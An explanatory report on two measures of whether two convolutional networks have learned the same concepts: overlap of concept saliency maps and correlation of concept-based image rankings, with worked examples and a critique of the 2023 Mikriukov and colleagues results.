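# Saliency-based and ranking-based measures of whether two neural networks have learned the same concepts

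## What is compared when two networks are said to have learned the same concepts?

Saliency-based and ranking-based measures are two methods for estimating how far two neural networks have learned the same concepts. In image recognition research, a concept is a feature of a picture that people can name, such as "head", "wheel" or "green". Researchers also use the word for a recurring activity pattern inside a network, which may have no name. Both methods find concepts inside each of two trained networks and calculate a score for how well those concepts agree. The saliency-based measure compares the image regions in which the matched concepts are active. The ranking-based measure sorts the same images by how strongly a concept is present in each network, then compares the two orders. *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) compares the two measures.

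Equal accuracy does not show that two networks have learned the same concepts. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes functional similarity, which concerns the networks' outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns their intermediate layers, and notes that similar outputs can result from different representations. This is an instance of the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's 2001 term for several competing models describing the same data equally well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) includes among the forms of this effect the case where equally accurate models make the same predictions but rely on different evidence.

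Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) note in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* that two ways of pretraining a network can give similar performance on some datasets and still transfer poorly to others. Their experiments include ResNet-50 and ViT-S, two image classifiers with very different designs but roughly equal overall performance. Finding out whether such a pair has learned the same features requires examining their internal representations.

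### Layers, activations and the trouble with matching neurons

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. A layer's activation is the set of numbers it produces for one input. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), the type Mikriukov and colleagues built their measures for, an activation is a grid of positions with one number per channel at each position. Each channel holds the responses of one learned filter across the grid. For a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, a layer might produce a grid of 20 by 15 positions with 512 channels, which makes 300 lists of 512 numbers. The grid roughly keeps the photograph's layout, so its top left corner corresponds to the top left of the photograph.

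If the second network has a different number of channels in the layer of interest, say 960, we cannot subtract one activation from the other. Equal widths would not help much, because the numbering of channels is arbitrary, and channel 17 in one network has no special tie to channel 17 in the other. We can shuffle the units of a layer, along with their outgoing weights, and the network will behave exactly as before.

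One way to compare two networks is to match each unit in one with the most similar unit in the other. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried this on four networks with the same architecture but different random starting points. The networks' accuracies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers recorded each unit's activation over the whole validation set, then found the unit in the same layer of another network with the highest correlation. Some units had a nearly perfect match, but for others the highest correlation was only about 0.3. Requiring one-to-one matches made some pairs much worse. The researchers hypothesize that one network may use six filters to cover the variety of human faces while the other uses five, which would leave the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner.

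*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) found less similarity, reporting that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons learns similar representations in different networks. The two findings probably conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues graded partners by correlation, whereas the 2018 work counted groups of neurons that matched within a set tolerance, and a fairly good partner can fail that test. Units can also be mismatched in networks that have learned much the same features. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) suggests this is because different models may embed the same features in different arrangements of units.

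Unit matching can still work in some cases. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes soft matching for layers of unequal width, in which each unit gets a set of non-negative weights spread over several units of the other layer instead of one partner. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical case in which individual units match up to rescaling, provided that the task is hard enough and two adjacent layers of one network agree with those of the other up to an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift). So one-to-one matching fails for many trained networks, but this failure is not inevitable. Still, a list of matched units does not show what the two networks have in common, and concept-based measures address this gap.

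### Concepts as directions in a layer

The 512 numbers at one grid position are the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space. Concept-based methods assume that a direction in this space can represent a concept, even when no single channel does. Such a direction is called a concept vector, and there are two common ways to find one.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, learn the vector from examples. To obtain the concept "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things (30 were enough in some of their experiments) and a second set of random pictures. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer, flattening the grid for each picture into a list of width × height × channels numbers. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by finding a vector *v* and an offset *b* such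 that *v·a* + *b* is positive for the activation *a* of a striped picture and negative for that of a random one, as far as the data allow. The points where *v·a* + *b* equals zero form a flat boundary. The vector *v*, called the concept activation vector (CAV), is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side.

Mikriukov and colleagues use a shorter vector for the ranking-based measure. They average each channel over height and width before training the classifier, which leaves one number per channel. The shorter vector takes less computation, is more stable, and does not depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

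A CAV deserves some suspicion because, as Kim and colleagues warn, even a randomly chosen set of images will produce one. They guard against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times, with different random images and checking that the results stay consistent. The example images can also contain misleading cues. If most of the "striped" photographs show animals on grass, the classifier may rely on the grass. *ConEx* (2026) builds its CAVs from segmented concept regions instead of full images to keep the background out.

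The other way needs no labels. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, introduced a method known as ICE, which mines concepts from the activations by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Take *n* images and stack the activations of all their grid positions into a table *A*, with one row per position and one column per channel. NMF looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

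*A* ≈ *W M*, with every entry of *W* and *M* zero or greater.

Each row of *M* is a concept vector, with one number per channel. Each row of *W* belongs to one position in one image and lists how much of every concept is present there. The algorithm adjusts both tables to make the difference between *A* and *WM* as small as possible, and the analyst decides beforehand how many concepts there should be. (The letters change from paper to paper. Kondapaneni and colleagues write *A* ≈ *UW*, where *W* holds the concept vectors and *U* the amounts.)

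In an invented example with three channels and two concepts, let the concept vectors be (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A position with the activation (2, 5, 3) equals twice the first vector plus once the second, so its row in *W* is (2, 1). Because no entry can be negative, concepts cannot cancel each other. This suits CNNs, many of which set negative activations to zero, and it tends to give patterns that look like parts of things. Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with principal component analysis (PCA), an older factorisation that allows negative entries. PCA reproduced the networks' predictions slightly better, but NMF did better in the experiments where people had to recognise and label the concepts. A mined concept may not have a name, so a person has to look at the images where it is strongest and decide whether it does.

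### Pixel saliency maps and concept saliency maps

"Saliency" has a different meaning here than in "pixel saliency map", which is what most readers who know the word will think of. A pixel saliency map shows how much each pixel influenced a network's output. The simplest kind, described by Kim and colleagues, is the derivative of a class score, such as the score for "zebra", with respect to each pixel. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the zebra score a good deal. Each map covers only one image and one class. It also does not show which property of a region mattered. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball, where the map does not show whether the round shape or the dimples influenced the output.

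A concept saliency map shows where in an image a concept is active inside a layer. ICE already has these values in the table *W*, so the map is made by taking the concept's column, selecting the rows that belong to the image, putting them back into their grid, and enlarging the grid to the size of the image. A map can also be made from a CAV. De Santis and colleagues reduce the CAV to one weight per channel, add up the channels with those weights, and set negative results to zero. *ConEx* uses nearly the same method. No class score is used in either case.

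A concept saliency map therefore does not measure how much the concept influences the output. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) draw two maps for each concept in a deepfake detector, one for its presence and one for its contribution to the prediction. Of their 16 concepts, four were present in the images but had a negligible effect on the prediction.

Papers differ in how they compute a concept's map for a new image. Zhang and colleagues run the factorisation again with the concept vectors held fixed. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, take the dot product of the activation at each position with each concept vector, which is quicker but can give different results. In the invented layer above, a position with the activation (0, 1, 3) contains only the second concept, so the factorisation assigns the first concept a weight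 of 0. The dot product with the first concept's vector, (1, 2, 0), is 2. When two concept vectors share channels, one concept can therefore appear faintly in the other's map under the quicker method.

### Finding common ground between two networks

Within a single layer, one can compare two concept vectors by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Between two networks, this fails for the same reasons as neuron matching. The angle between a vector of 512 numbers and a vector of 960 numbers is undefined, and the angle between two vectors of 512 numbers would depend on the arbitrary numbering of the channels. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore argue in the 2024 paper that one must first project concepts from different networks into a common space.

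Both measures rely on the networks sharing their inputs. A concept saliency map enlarged to the size of the photograph covers the same pixels whichever network it came from, so one can overlay maps from the two networks. Alternatively, one can reduce a concept to a single score per image. Two hundred images then give two hundred scores per concept in each network, in the same order, and the number of channels no longer matters. Kondapaneni and colleagues give the example of red: if both networks have a concept that responds to red, both should show a spike when a red object appears, so their scores over the same images should be correlated.

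*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead places neurons from any layer or architecture in a shared semantic space, where cosine similarity works again. It also notes that semantically similar features may serve quite different functions. For example, the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish (a fish) are similar in meaning, but a model may use them differently when it has to tell the two animals apart.

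### The 2023 paper and its labels

Georgii Mikriukov, Gesina Schwalbe, Christian Hellert and Korinna Bade wanted a way to compare the knowledge inside CNNs for safety-critical uses such as automated driving. They studied three object detectors of different design, YOLOv5s, SSD and Faster R-CNN, all trained on the same photo collection. They first asked whether the layers of two networks contain similar concepts, and how similar these are. To answer this, they mined concepts with ICE and measured how much the concepts' saliency maps overlap. They call this measure Unsupervised Concept Similarity (UCS), and this report calls it the overlap score. They also asked how similarly two layers arrange images around concepts that the analyst has chosen in advance. For this, they trained CAVs and correlated the two layers' image scores. They call this second measure Supervised Feature Space Similarity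 (SFSS), and this report calls it the ranking score.

The paper mostly uses the terms "unsupervised" and "supervised" for its two methods. The labels "saliency-based" and "ranking-based" appear in the slides that Mikriukov and colleagues presented at a workshop in Turin in September 2023. The first pair of terms refers to how one obtains the concepts, and the second to how one compares them. The 2023 paper always compares mined concepts with the overlap score and labelled concepts with the ranking score, but other combinations are possible. De Santis and colleagues draw maps from labelled concepts, and Kondapaneni and colleagues correlate scores for mined ones. So if the two measures disagree about a pair of networks, the cause may be either the concepts or the method of comparison.

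In the ranking score, "ranking" means ordering images by one concept. Kim and colleagues checked their CAVs this way by sorting pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. Elsewhere in the field, ranking means ordering concepts by their importance for a prediction. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses this second meaning for models that first predict named concepts and then derive the class from them. It lists each model's ten most important concepts according to SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Equally accurate models relied on different concepts. Two networks could therefore sort a thousand street photographs identically by "wheel", and earn a perfect ranking score for that concept, even if "wheel" is the main evidence for "bus" in one network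 and hardly matters in the other.

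## How are concept saliency maps compared, and what can distort the result?

If two networks have both learned "hair", their concept saliency maps for hair should highlight roughly the same part of the same photograph. The overlap score measures how closely the highlighted areas match. Computing it takes several steps, most of which require choosing a setting.

### From saliency maps to a score

The analyst picks one layer in each network, runs a set of photographs through both networks, and extracts a fixed number of concepts from each layer by NMF. The two factorisations are independent, so concept 3 in one network need not correspond to concept 3 in the other. The analyst then computes a concept saliency map for every concept on every photograph in a separate test set. Each map initially has the same coarse grid as its layer.

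These maps cannot be overlaid directly because two layers usually differ in value range and grid size. Mikriukov and colleagues first rescale each map's values to run from 0 to 1. They then enlarge the map to a fixed size, such as that of the photograph, by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest grid positions. Finally, they switch on the pixels above the binarisation threshold and switch off the rest, which leaves one binary mask per concept and photograph.

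The similarity of two masks is their intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index:

IoU = (pixels that are on in both masks) / (pixels that are on in at least one mask)

An IoU of 1 means that the masks coincide, and 0 means that they share no pixel. The overlap score for concept *i* in the first layer and concept *j* in the second is the mean IoU over the *N* test photographs:

UCS(*i*, *j*) = (1/*N*) × [IoU in photograph 1 + IoU in photograph 2 + … + IoU in photograph *N*]

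Nobody knows beforehand which concepts match, so the analyst computes the score for every pair. With five concepts per layer, this gives a table of 25 scores. The method does not combine these into a single score for the two layers, so a person has to judge from the table how well the layers match.

In an invented example, two networks each produce a three-by-three map for the same photograph, so neither map needs to be enlarged. The lowest value in each map is 0, so dividing each map by its highest value scales it to the range from 0 to 1.

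| Row of the grid | Network A, raw | Network A, rescaled | Network B, raw | Network B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 6, 1 | 0, 0.6, 0.1 | 5, 50, 20 | 0.1, 1, 0.4 |
| Middle | 3, 10, 4 | 0.3, 1, 0.4 | 0, 35, 30 | 0, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Bottom | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 10, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0 |

At a threshold of 0.25, network A's mask consists of the top centre position and the whole middle row. Network B's mask consists of the centre and right positions of the top and middle rows. The masks share three positions and together cover five, so the IoU is 3/5, or 0.6. If a second photograph gave an IoU of 0.2, the overlap score for the two photographs would be 0.4.

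At a threshold of 0.5, A's mask contains two positions and B's contains three, including both of A's, so the IoU is 2/3. Raising the threshold to 0.75 on the same maps leaves one position in each mask. These positions are different, so the IoU falls to 0.

Mikriukov and colleagues describe rescaling each map separately, which sets its highest value to 1 even if the concept is absent from the photograph. In that case, the rescaling stretches faint stray activity over the full range, and the threshold turns it into a mask. Suppose that a concept appears in 40 of 100 test photographs, and that the two networks' masks overlap at 0.7 in those 40 and at 0.05 in the other 60. The average score is then 0.31, although the networks agree well where the concept is present. Rescaling over the whole test set would avoid this, but both masks would then be empty in many photographs. The IoU would be zero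 divided by zero, and the analyst would have to decide whether two empty masks count as agreement.

### Results for three object detectors

Mikriukov and colleagues compared three detectors with different backbones (the part of a detector that extracts features from the image). YOLOv5s uses DarkNet, SSD uses VGG and Faster R-CNN uses MobileNetV3. All three were trained on MS COCO, a collection of photographs of objects in many settings.

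The researchers used two image collections because they expected the variety of the images to matter. CelebA contains more than 200,000 similar-looking photographs of celebrity faces. The selection from MS COCO shows people in various poses and places, each filling a box of at least 20,000 pixels. The researchers mined five concepts per layer from 100 CelebA images and ten per layer from 300 MS COCO images. They tested on another 100 images from each collection, with a binarisation threshold of 0.25.

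They then inspected the masks and score tables for different layers and chose the layer in each network where the concepts matched best. On CelebA, all five concepts in these layers made sense to a human viewer, and the same five appeared in all three networks. The table gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, followed by averages of the published values.

| Concept | YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5s and SSD | SSD and Faster R-CNN |
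|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 81.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Upper face | 64.8 | 68.7 | 53.3 |
| Lower face | 49.1 | 65.6 | 38.9 |
| Neck | 73.2 | 50.7 | 48.1 |
| Hair | 52.4 | 49.4 | 48.3 |
| Mean of the 5 matched pairs | 64.3 | 59.1 | 50.3 |
| Mean of the 20 mismatched pairs | 15.3 | 11.2 | 12.6 |

Concepts with the same label overlap four to five times as much as concepts with different labels. This is good evidence that the three networks divide faces into similar regions. However, the researchers chose the layers partly using these scores, so the result is a best case.

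The results on MS COCO were less clear. Some of the mined concepts had no clear meaning, and some had no counterpart in the other networks. Among the most similar pairs, the researchers recognised "legs", "head" and "background". They attribute the difference to the variety of the photographs, because meaningful concepts are harder to mine when every image contains different things, and they recommend homogeneous images for such comparisons. That explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in the number of concepts, which the researchers name as a main influence on whether matching layers are found. The rescaling may also contribute, because almost every portrait shows hair and a neck, whereas many photographs of people do not show their legs.

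### How firm is the one-to-one match?

Mikriukov and colleagues report a one-to-one correspondence between the CelebA concepts in the selected layers. The scores fully support this for the two comparisons that involve YOLOv5s, where each concept scores highest with the concept of the same label, whichever network one starts from.

The match between SSD and Faster R-CNN is less clear. SSD's lower-face concept overlaps Faster R-CNN's lower face (38.9) and upper face (38.5) almost equally, and Faster R-CNN's lower face overlaps SSD's neck (40.8) more than SSD's lower face. If every concept must have exactly one partner, pairing concepts with the same label still gives the highest total overlap by a wide margin, but a concept's closest match doesn't always have the same label.

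In these near misses, Faster R-CNN's regions seem to sit somewhat lower in the picture than SSD's. Faster R-CNN's hair overlaps SSD's upper face at 34.2, its upper face overlaps SSD's lower face at 38.5, and its lower face overlaps SSD's neck at 40.8. The reverse pairs overlap much less, at 12.5 for Faster R-CNN's upper face and SSD's hair, 8.5 for its lower face and SSD's upper face, and 9.9 for its neck and SSD's lower face. The comparison with YOLOv5s shows a weaker shift of the same kind. The networks may divide a face at different heights, but a small offset in how each layer's grid lines up with the photograph could produce similar scores. Such an offset would lower the scores of concepts that are otherwise identical. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

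The paper also gives two examples of layers that match poorly, again on CelebA. The first compares deeper layers of YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, where several concepts have more than one counterpart. One YOLOv5s concept scores 46.9 with one Faster R-CNN concept and 47.9 with another. The second compares earlier layers of YOLOv5s and SSD, where one SSD concept has no counterpart because it scores no more than 5.7 with any of the five YOLOv5s concepts.

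We can compare these examples with the selected layers by finding the pairing of concepts that gives the highest average over the five scores. The second example averages 23.9, clearly lower than anything in the table above. The first averages 46.5, not far below the 50.3 for SSD and Faster R-CNN in their best layers, yet the paper treats the SSD and Faster R-CNN result as a one-to-one match and the first example as a failed one. The difference is the size of the gap between each concept's best and second-best scores, and there is no fixed rule for how large that gap has to be.

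A concept can also have several counterparts when the layers are well chosen. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, computed a separate concept vector for each image instead of one for the whole set. When they clustered the vectors for "car", they found groups for near, mid-distance and distant cars in several networks. If one network had a single concept for cars and another had separate concepts for near and distant cars, the single concept would overlap each of the two in only some of the photographs. The score table would then show two middling matches, which would be correct because the networks divide the concept differently.

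### How the threshold changes the verdict

Mikriukov and colleagues repeated the comparison of YOLOv5s and SSD with higher binarisation thresholds. The layers, concepts and photographs stayed the same.

| Concept | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper face | 68.7 | 61.7 | 40.3 |
| Lower face | 65.6 | 58.8 | 33.2 |
| Background | 60.9 | 30.7 | 6.4 |
| Neck | 50.7 | 31.7 | 7.9 |
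| Hair | 49.4 | 42.4 | 20.5 |
| Mean of the 5 matched pairs | 59.1 | 45.1 | 21.7 |
| Mean of the 20 mismatched pairs | 11.2 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 0.25, the two networks appear to have much the same concept of background, but at 0.75 they appear to have almost nothing in common there. Raising the threshold also changes which concepts rank as most similar, with background dropping from third place to last and hair rising from last to third.

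The pairing is more stable, since each concept scores highest with its labelled partner at all three thresholds. For this pair of layers, the score is therefore fairly reliable for identifying which concepts correspond, but it is a poor measure of how much they do.

No threshold is obviously correct. A higher threshold lowers the scores of matching concepts, but it separates neighbouring regions much better. For example, the overlap between YOLOv5s's upper face and SSD's lower face falls from 26.2 at a threshold of 0.25 to 11.2 at 0.5 and 0.2 at 0.75.

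The scores fall so steeply because, at high thresholds, they depend on little more than the positions of the peaks, and a displacement of one cell is enough to reduce the IoU to 0. Suppose that in a single row of a layer's grid, network A has the value 1 at one position and 0 at all others, while network B has its 1 at the adjacent position. After the enlargement, each map has a peak that slopes down evenly to zero over one grid cell on either side. At a threshold of 0.25, each mask is 1.5 cells wide, and the two share half a cell out of a combined 2.5, which gives an IoU of 0.2. At 0.5, each mask is one cell wide and the masks only touch, so the IoU is 0. The effect is strongest for large regions without a distinct centre, since two networks may both respond to the entire background and still have their strongest responses in different corners.

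Mikriukov and colleagues regard a concept as more robust if its score falls less at higher thresholds, and by this standard the upper and lower face are the most robust of the five concepts. This is a fair description of the masks, but it does not establish that the networks have learned "upper face" more securely than "background", because the fall in score also depends on how compact a region is and how sharply its map rises at the edges.

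### How much overlap would chance produce?

Two masks can overlap without having anything to do with each other. Let the first cover a fraction *p* of the image and the second a fraction *q*. If their positions are independent, a pixel that is on in the first mask has a probability of *q* of being on in the second. The masks therefore share a fraction of about *pq*. Together they cover *p* + *q*, minus the shared part, which this sum counts twice. The overlap to be expected by chance is then approximately

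*pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*).

This estimate is approximate because the average of a ratio is not quite the ratio of the averages. It gives 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, for two masks that each cover half the image, and 0.01/0.19, or 0.05, for two that each cover a tenth. An overlap score of 33 is therefore strong evidence of a match for small masks but no evidence for large ones.

Mikriukov and colleagues do not report how much of the image their masks cover, so one can only estimate the chance level roughly, not subtract it from their scores. If five concepts divided the image equally, each mask would cover a fifth, and the formula would give 0.11, or 11 points. The mismatched pairs at a threshold of 0.25 averaged between 11.2 and 15.3, close to that estimate. Even the weakest labelled match (38.9) is well above it. The background scores deserve more caution because a background mask may well cover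 half of a portrait, in which case its size alone could account for 33 of the 60.9 points between YOLOv5s and SSD.

The average over mismatched pairs is an imperfect baseline because different concepts tend to occupy different places. Saliency maps for hair and neck, for example, overlap less than two randomly placed regions of the same size would, and such pairs lower the average. Between YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, the overlap of hair and neck is 3.0 or 8.8, depending on which network the hair map comes from.

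The threshold also affects the score expected by chance, because higher thresholds make the masks smaller. If two masks each cover a twentieth of the image, the formula gives 0.026. So the background score of 6.4 at a threshold of 0.75 may be above chance, even though it looks like a complete mismatch. Scores at different thresholds therefore can't be compared directly.

### Mask size and map resolution

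Chance sets the lower end of the scale, and the sizes of the masks also limit its upper end. If one mask covers a fraction *p* of the image and the other a smaller fraction *q*, the IoU cannot exceed *q*/*p*, which it reaches when the smaller mask lies entirely inside the larger one. Suppose one network responds to whole wheels and the other only to hubs, which take up a quarter of the wheel's area. The score for the two concepts can then never rise above 25, even if both networks find every single wheel. (The ranking score depends much less on this, because it uses one number per image and no outlines.)

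Region sizes differ between architectures. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) broke images into concept regions at four layers of several image classifiers. In the second of these layers, an average region covered 6.8% of the image in VGG16 and 11.9% in ResNet50, both CNNs, and 24.4% in ViT-b, a vision transformer. Vision transformers can combine information from distant parts of an image even in their early layers. If masks for the overlap score had these sizes, an average-sized VGG16 concept could score at most 28 with an average-sized ViT-b concept and at most 57 with an average-sized ResNet50 concept.

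By the fourth layer the differences had almost disappeared, with average regions of 46.8% to 54.1%. The ceiling is no longer a problem there, but larger regions overlap more by chance. For VGG16 and ResNet50, the formula gives a chance overlap of about 0.05 in the second layer and 0.31 in the fourth. A rise in scores from 5 to 31 between these layers could therefore be due entirely to larger masks, rather than to the networks growing more alike with depth.

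These percentages do not transfer directly to the detectors of Mikriukov and colleagues. Kowal and colleagues find regions by clustering activations, not by thresholding NMF maps. Their procedure starts at the deepest layer and subdivides its regions towards the input, so regions in earlier layers are bound to be smaller. For comparison, they also tested a method that first divides the image by colour. Its segments covered 1.0% to 2.8% of the image in every layer and network, so the choice of mining method can affect mask size as much as the network does.

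Differences in grid resolution between layers also distort the comparison. A 640 by 480 pixel photograph might become a 40 by 30 grid at one layer and a 20 by 15 grid at another. Bilinear interpolation gives both maps the same number of pixels, but it smooths the coarser map without restoring the detail that the layer lost.

In the extreme case, a concept is active at just one grid position. After the enlargement, its mask covers about 1.6 grid cells at a threshold of 0.25, 0.6 cells at 0.5 and 0.14 cells at 0.75. If the other network's cells are twice as wide and twice as high, its mask is four times as large at each threshold, so the IoU is 0.25 even if both masks have the same centre. Concepts usually spread over several positions, which makes the effect milder, but small things such as eyes or distant pedestrians come close to the extreme case.

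Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that the maps' low and unequal resolution is a limitation. They suggest that one could choose the scaling factor separately for each pair of layers, but note that scores for different pairs would then no longer be comparable. Finding the best-matching layers depends on comparing these scores.

### Aligned faces and concepts in the same place

The chance formula assumes that the positions of the two masks are independent. In CelebA they are not, because the faces sit in nearly the same place in every picture. If two unrelated concepts each cover a tenth of the image, but always fall within the same central fifth, each mask covers half of that fifth. The expected overlap is then 0.33 instead of 0.05. A concept that only responded to the centre of the picture would therefore get a fairly high overlap score with "upper face".

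Mikriukov and colleagues recommend using homogeneous images because clean concepts are easier to mine from them, but such images also raise the overlap between concepts that merely share a location. Either effect, or both, could explain why the correspondence is clear on CelebA and patchy on MS COCO.

A simple control would be to compare each mask from one network with the other network's mask for a *different* photograph. Any overlap that remains comes from the pictures' common layout, so only the overlap that disappears shows that both networks respond to what is in the particular photograph. On portraits, much of the overlap would probably remain. The 2023 experiment did not include this control.

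Even with varied photographs, two different concepts can lie in the same place. One network might respond to the colour of a fire engine and the other to its shape. Both masks would cover the vehicle and the overlap score would be high, although the networks would react differently to a red post box. Mikriukov and colleagues check their concepts by looking at the masks, and call this manual inspection unavoidable. It guards against meaningless concepts, but is less useful for distinguishing concepts that share a location. A person who sees a mask over the lower half of a face will call it "lower face", whether the network responds to the mouth, to skin or to a beard. The label and the score both depend on location, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the networks have learned the same concept. A better test would use photographs in which the two features occur separately,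 such as red post boxes and fire engines of other colours.

### Comparing maps without a threshold

To address the dependence on the binarisation threshold more directly, Mikriukov and colleagues propose comparing the concept saliency maps without turning them into binary masks, which they leave to future work. One way is to generalise the IoU by taking the smaller and the larger of the two values at every position, then dividing the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. In the three-by-three example above, the sums are 1.9 and 3.6, which gives a single result of 0.53 instead of the three conflicting results of 0.6, 0.67 and 0. A tiny change in a value near the threshold would also no longer switch a pixel on or off.

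The other distortions would remain: broad maps would overlap more than narrow ones by chance, a coarse grid would blur small objects, and the rescaling would inflate faint activity. Correlating concept strengths, as Kondapaneni and colleagues do, requires no masks.

*Local Concept Embeddings* offers two further ideas that could be borrowed for comparing networks, although Mikriukov and colleagues use them to fit concept vectors to hand-drawn outlines of objects. First, they resize all activation maps and outlines to 100 by 100, whichever layer or network the maps come from. Second, they keep the predicted maps continuous during fitting and give more weight to the pixels of small objects. If an object covers a tenth of the image, each of its pixels counts nine times as much as a background pixel, so the object and background have the same total weight. A similar weighting might reduce the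 influence of region size when comparing networks, but it would require outlines of the concepts, which mined concepts do not come with.

### Reuse in a study of altered images

In their 2024 study of adversarial attacks, Mikriukov and colleagues used the overlap score to compare concepts within each of five image classifiers. An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a network misclassifies it, for example by mistaking a fire engine for a taxi. The researchers mined concepts from the original and attacked images at the same layer, then used the score to see which of the original concepts were still present after the attack.

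In this setting, both sets of maps come from the same layer and have the same grid, so neither architecture nor resolution can make them differ. The threshold, the rescaling and the possibility of two concepts in the same place can still distort the comparison.

The researchers also replace part of the judgement by eye with a rule. They rearrange the columns of the score table to maximise the sum along the diagonal, which gives each original concept exactly one partner. They then count a concept as changed if its score with that partner is below a cut-off, and report the counts for cut-offs of 75, 50 and 25.

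In the 2023 paper, all 15 labelled matches on CelebA at a threshold of 0.25 score above 25, but only ten exceed 50 and only one (the background in YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN) exceeds 75. By the strictest of the three standards, almost none of the concepts that the paper presents as shared would count as the same. Scores should be higher within a single network than between two, so a strict cut-off makes more sense in the 2024 study, but the number of "changed" concepts there still depends heavily on the cut-off chosen.

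This problem affects the comparison between attacks less, because the same cut-off applies to all of them. BIM and PGD, which both alter a network's activations strongly, changed similar numbers of concepts. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest alteration that will fool the network, changed the fewest concepts in all five classifiers.

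## How does the ranking-based measure work, and what does it take for granted?

The ranking score uses no masks, so it needs no binarisation threshold, but the analyst has to choose the concepts in advance and supply examples of them. Most of the measure's weaknesses come from those examples and from reducing a whole grid of activations to a single number.

### From concept examples to a score

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether two layers, one in each network, represent the concept "head" similarly. The analyst trains a CAV for "head" in each layer, using the same example images and averaging the activations over all grid positions.

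The analyst then runs a separate set of test images through both networks and averages their activations in the same way. For each test image and each network, the concept score is the cosine of the angle between the CAV *v* and the averaged activation *x*:

cos(*v*, *x*) = (*v* · *x*) / (|*v*| |*x*|),

where |*v*| and |*x*| are the lengths of the two vectors. The Pearson correlation *r* between the two networks' series of cosines is the result for "head". The analyst repeats the procedure for the other concepts and averages the *M* correlations:

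SFSS(A, B) = (1/*M*) × [*r* for concept 1 + *r* for concept 2 + … + *r* for concept *M*]

Mikriukov and colleagues illustrate the method with four cosines from each layer, which are enough to work through the correlation by hand.

| Image | Layer A | Difference from A's mean (0.59) | Layer B | Difference from B's mean (0.575) | Product of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.315 | 0.104 |
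| 2 | 0.32 | −0.27 | 0.36 | −0.215 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.165 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.24 | −0.35 | 0.31 | −0.265 | 0.093 |

The products add up to 0.303. The squared differences add up to 0.388 for layer A and 0.243 for layer B. Pearson's *r* is the sum of the products divided by the square root of 0.388 × 0.243, which comes to 0.985. Both layers rank the images in the same order (1, 3, 2, 4), so the Spearman correlation is exactly 1.

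The cosine ignores how strongly a layer responds overall. In a layer with two channels, a CAV of (1, 0) points along the first channel. A photograph with an averaged activation of (2, 0) gets a cosine of 1, while one with (6, 8) gets only 0.6, although its first channel is three times as active. The concept score therefore measures how much a concept dominates the layer's response, so a close-up of one head against a plain wall may outrank a street scene with ten heads. If this lowers the rank of busy scenes in both networks, the correlation will rise for reasons unrelated to heads. An analyst can check for this by repeating the calculation with the dot product *v* · *x*.

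The last step, averaging over concepts, can also hide a disagreement. Correlations of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20 have the same average as three correlations of 0.70, but in the first case the networks agree on two concepts and hardly at all on the third. Researchers can easily publish the separate correlations alongside the average.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Mikriukov and colleagues label the comparison "Rank Order" in their slides, but it uses Pearson correlation, which compares values rather than ranks and ignores differences in scale and offset. If every cosine in one layer equals half the corresponding cosine in the other plus 0.1, the correlation is still 1. This is useful because layers of different widths and depths may produce cosines in different ranges. However, the relative sizes of the gaps between images still affect the correlation, and one image far from the rest can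 determine it.

Consider five photographs with cosines of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.90 in one network, and 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.90 in the other. The Pearson correlation is 0.998, although the first four photographs come in exactly the opposite order. Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one network and 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 in the other, and the squared rank differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 0 = 20. For *n* images without ties, Spearman's formula is

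1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

which here gives 1 − 120/120 = 0.

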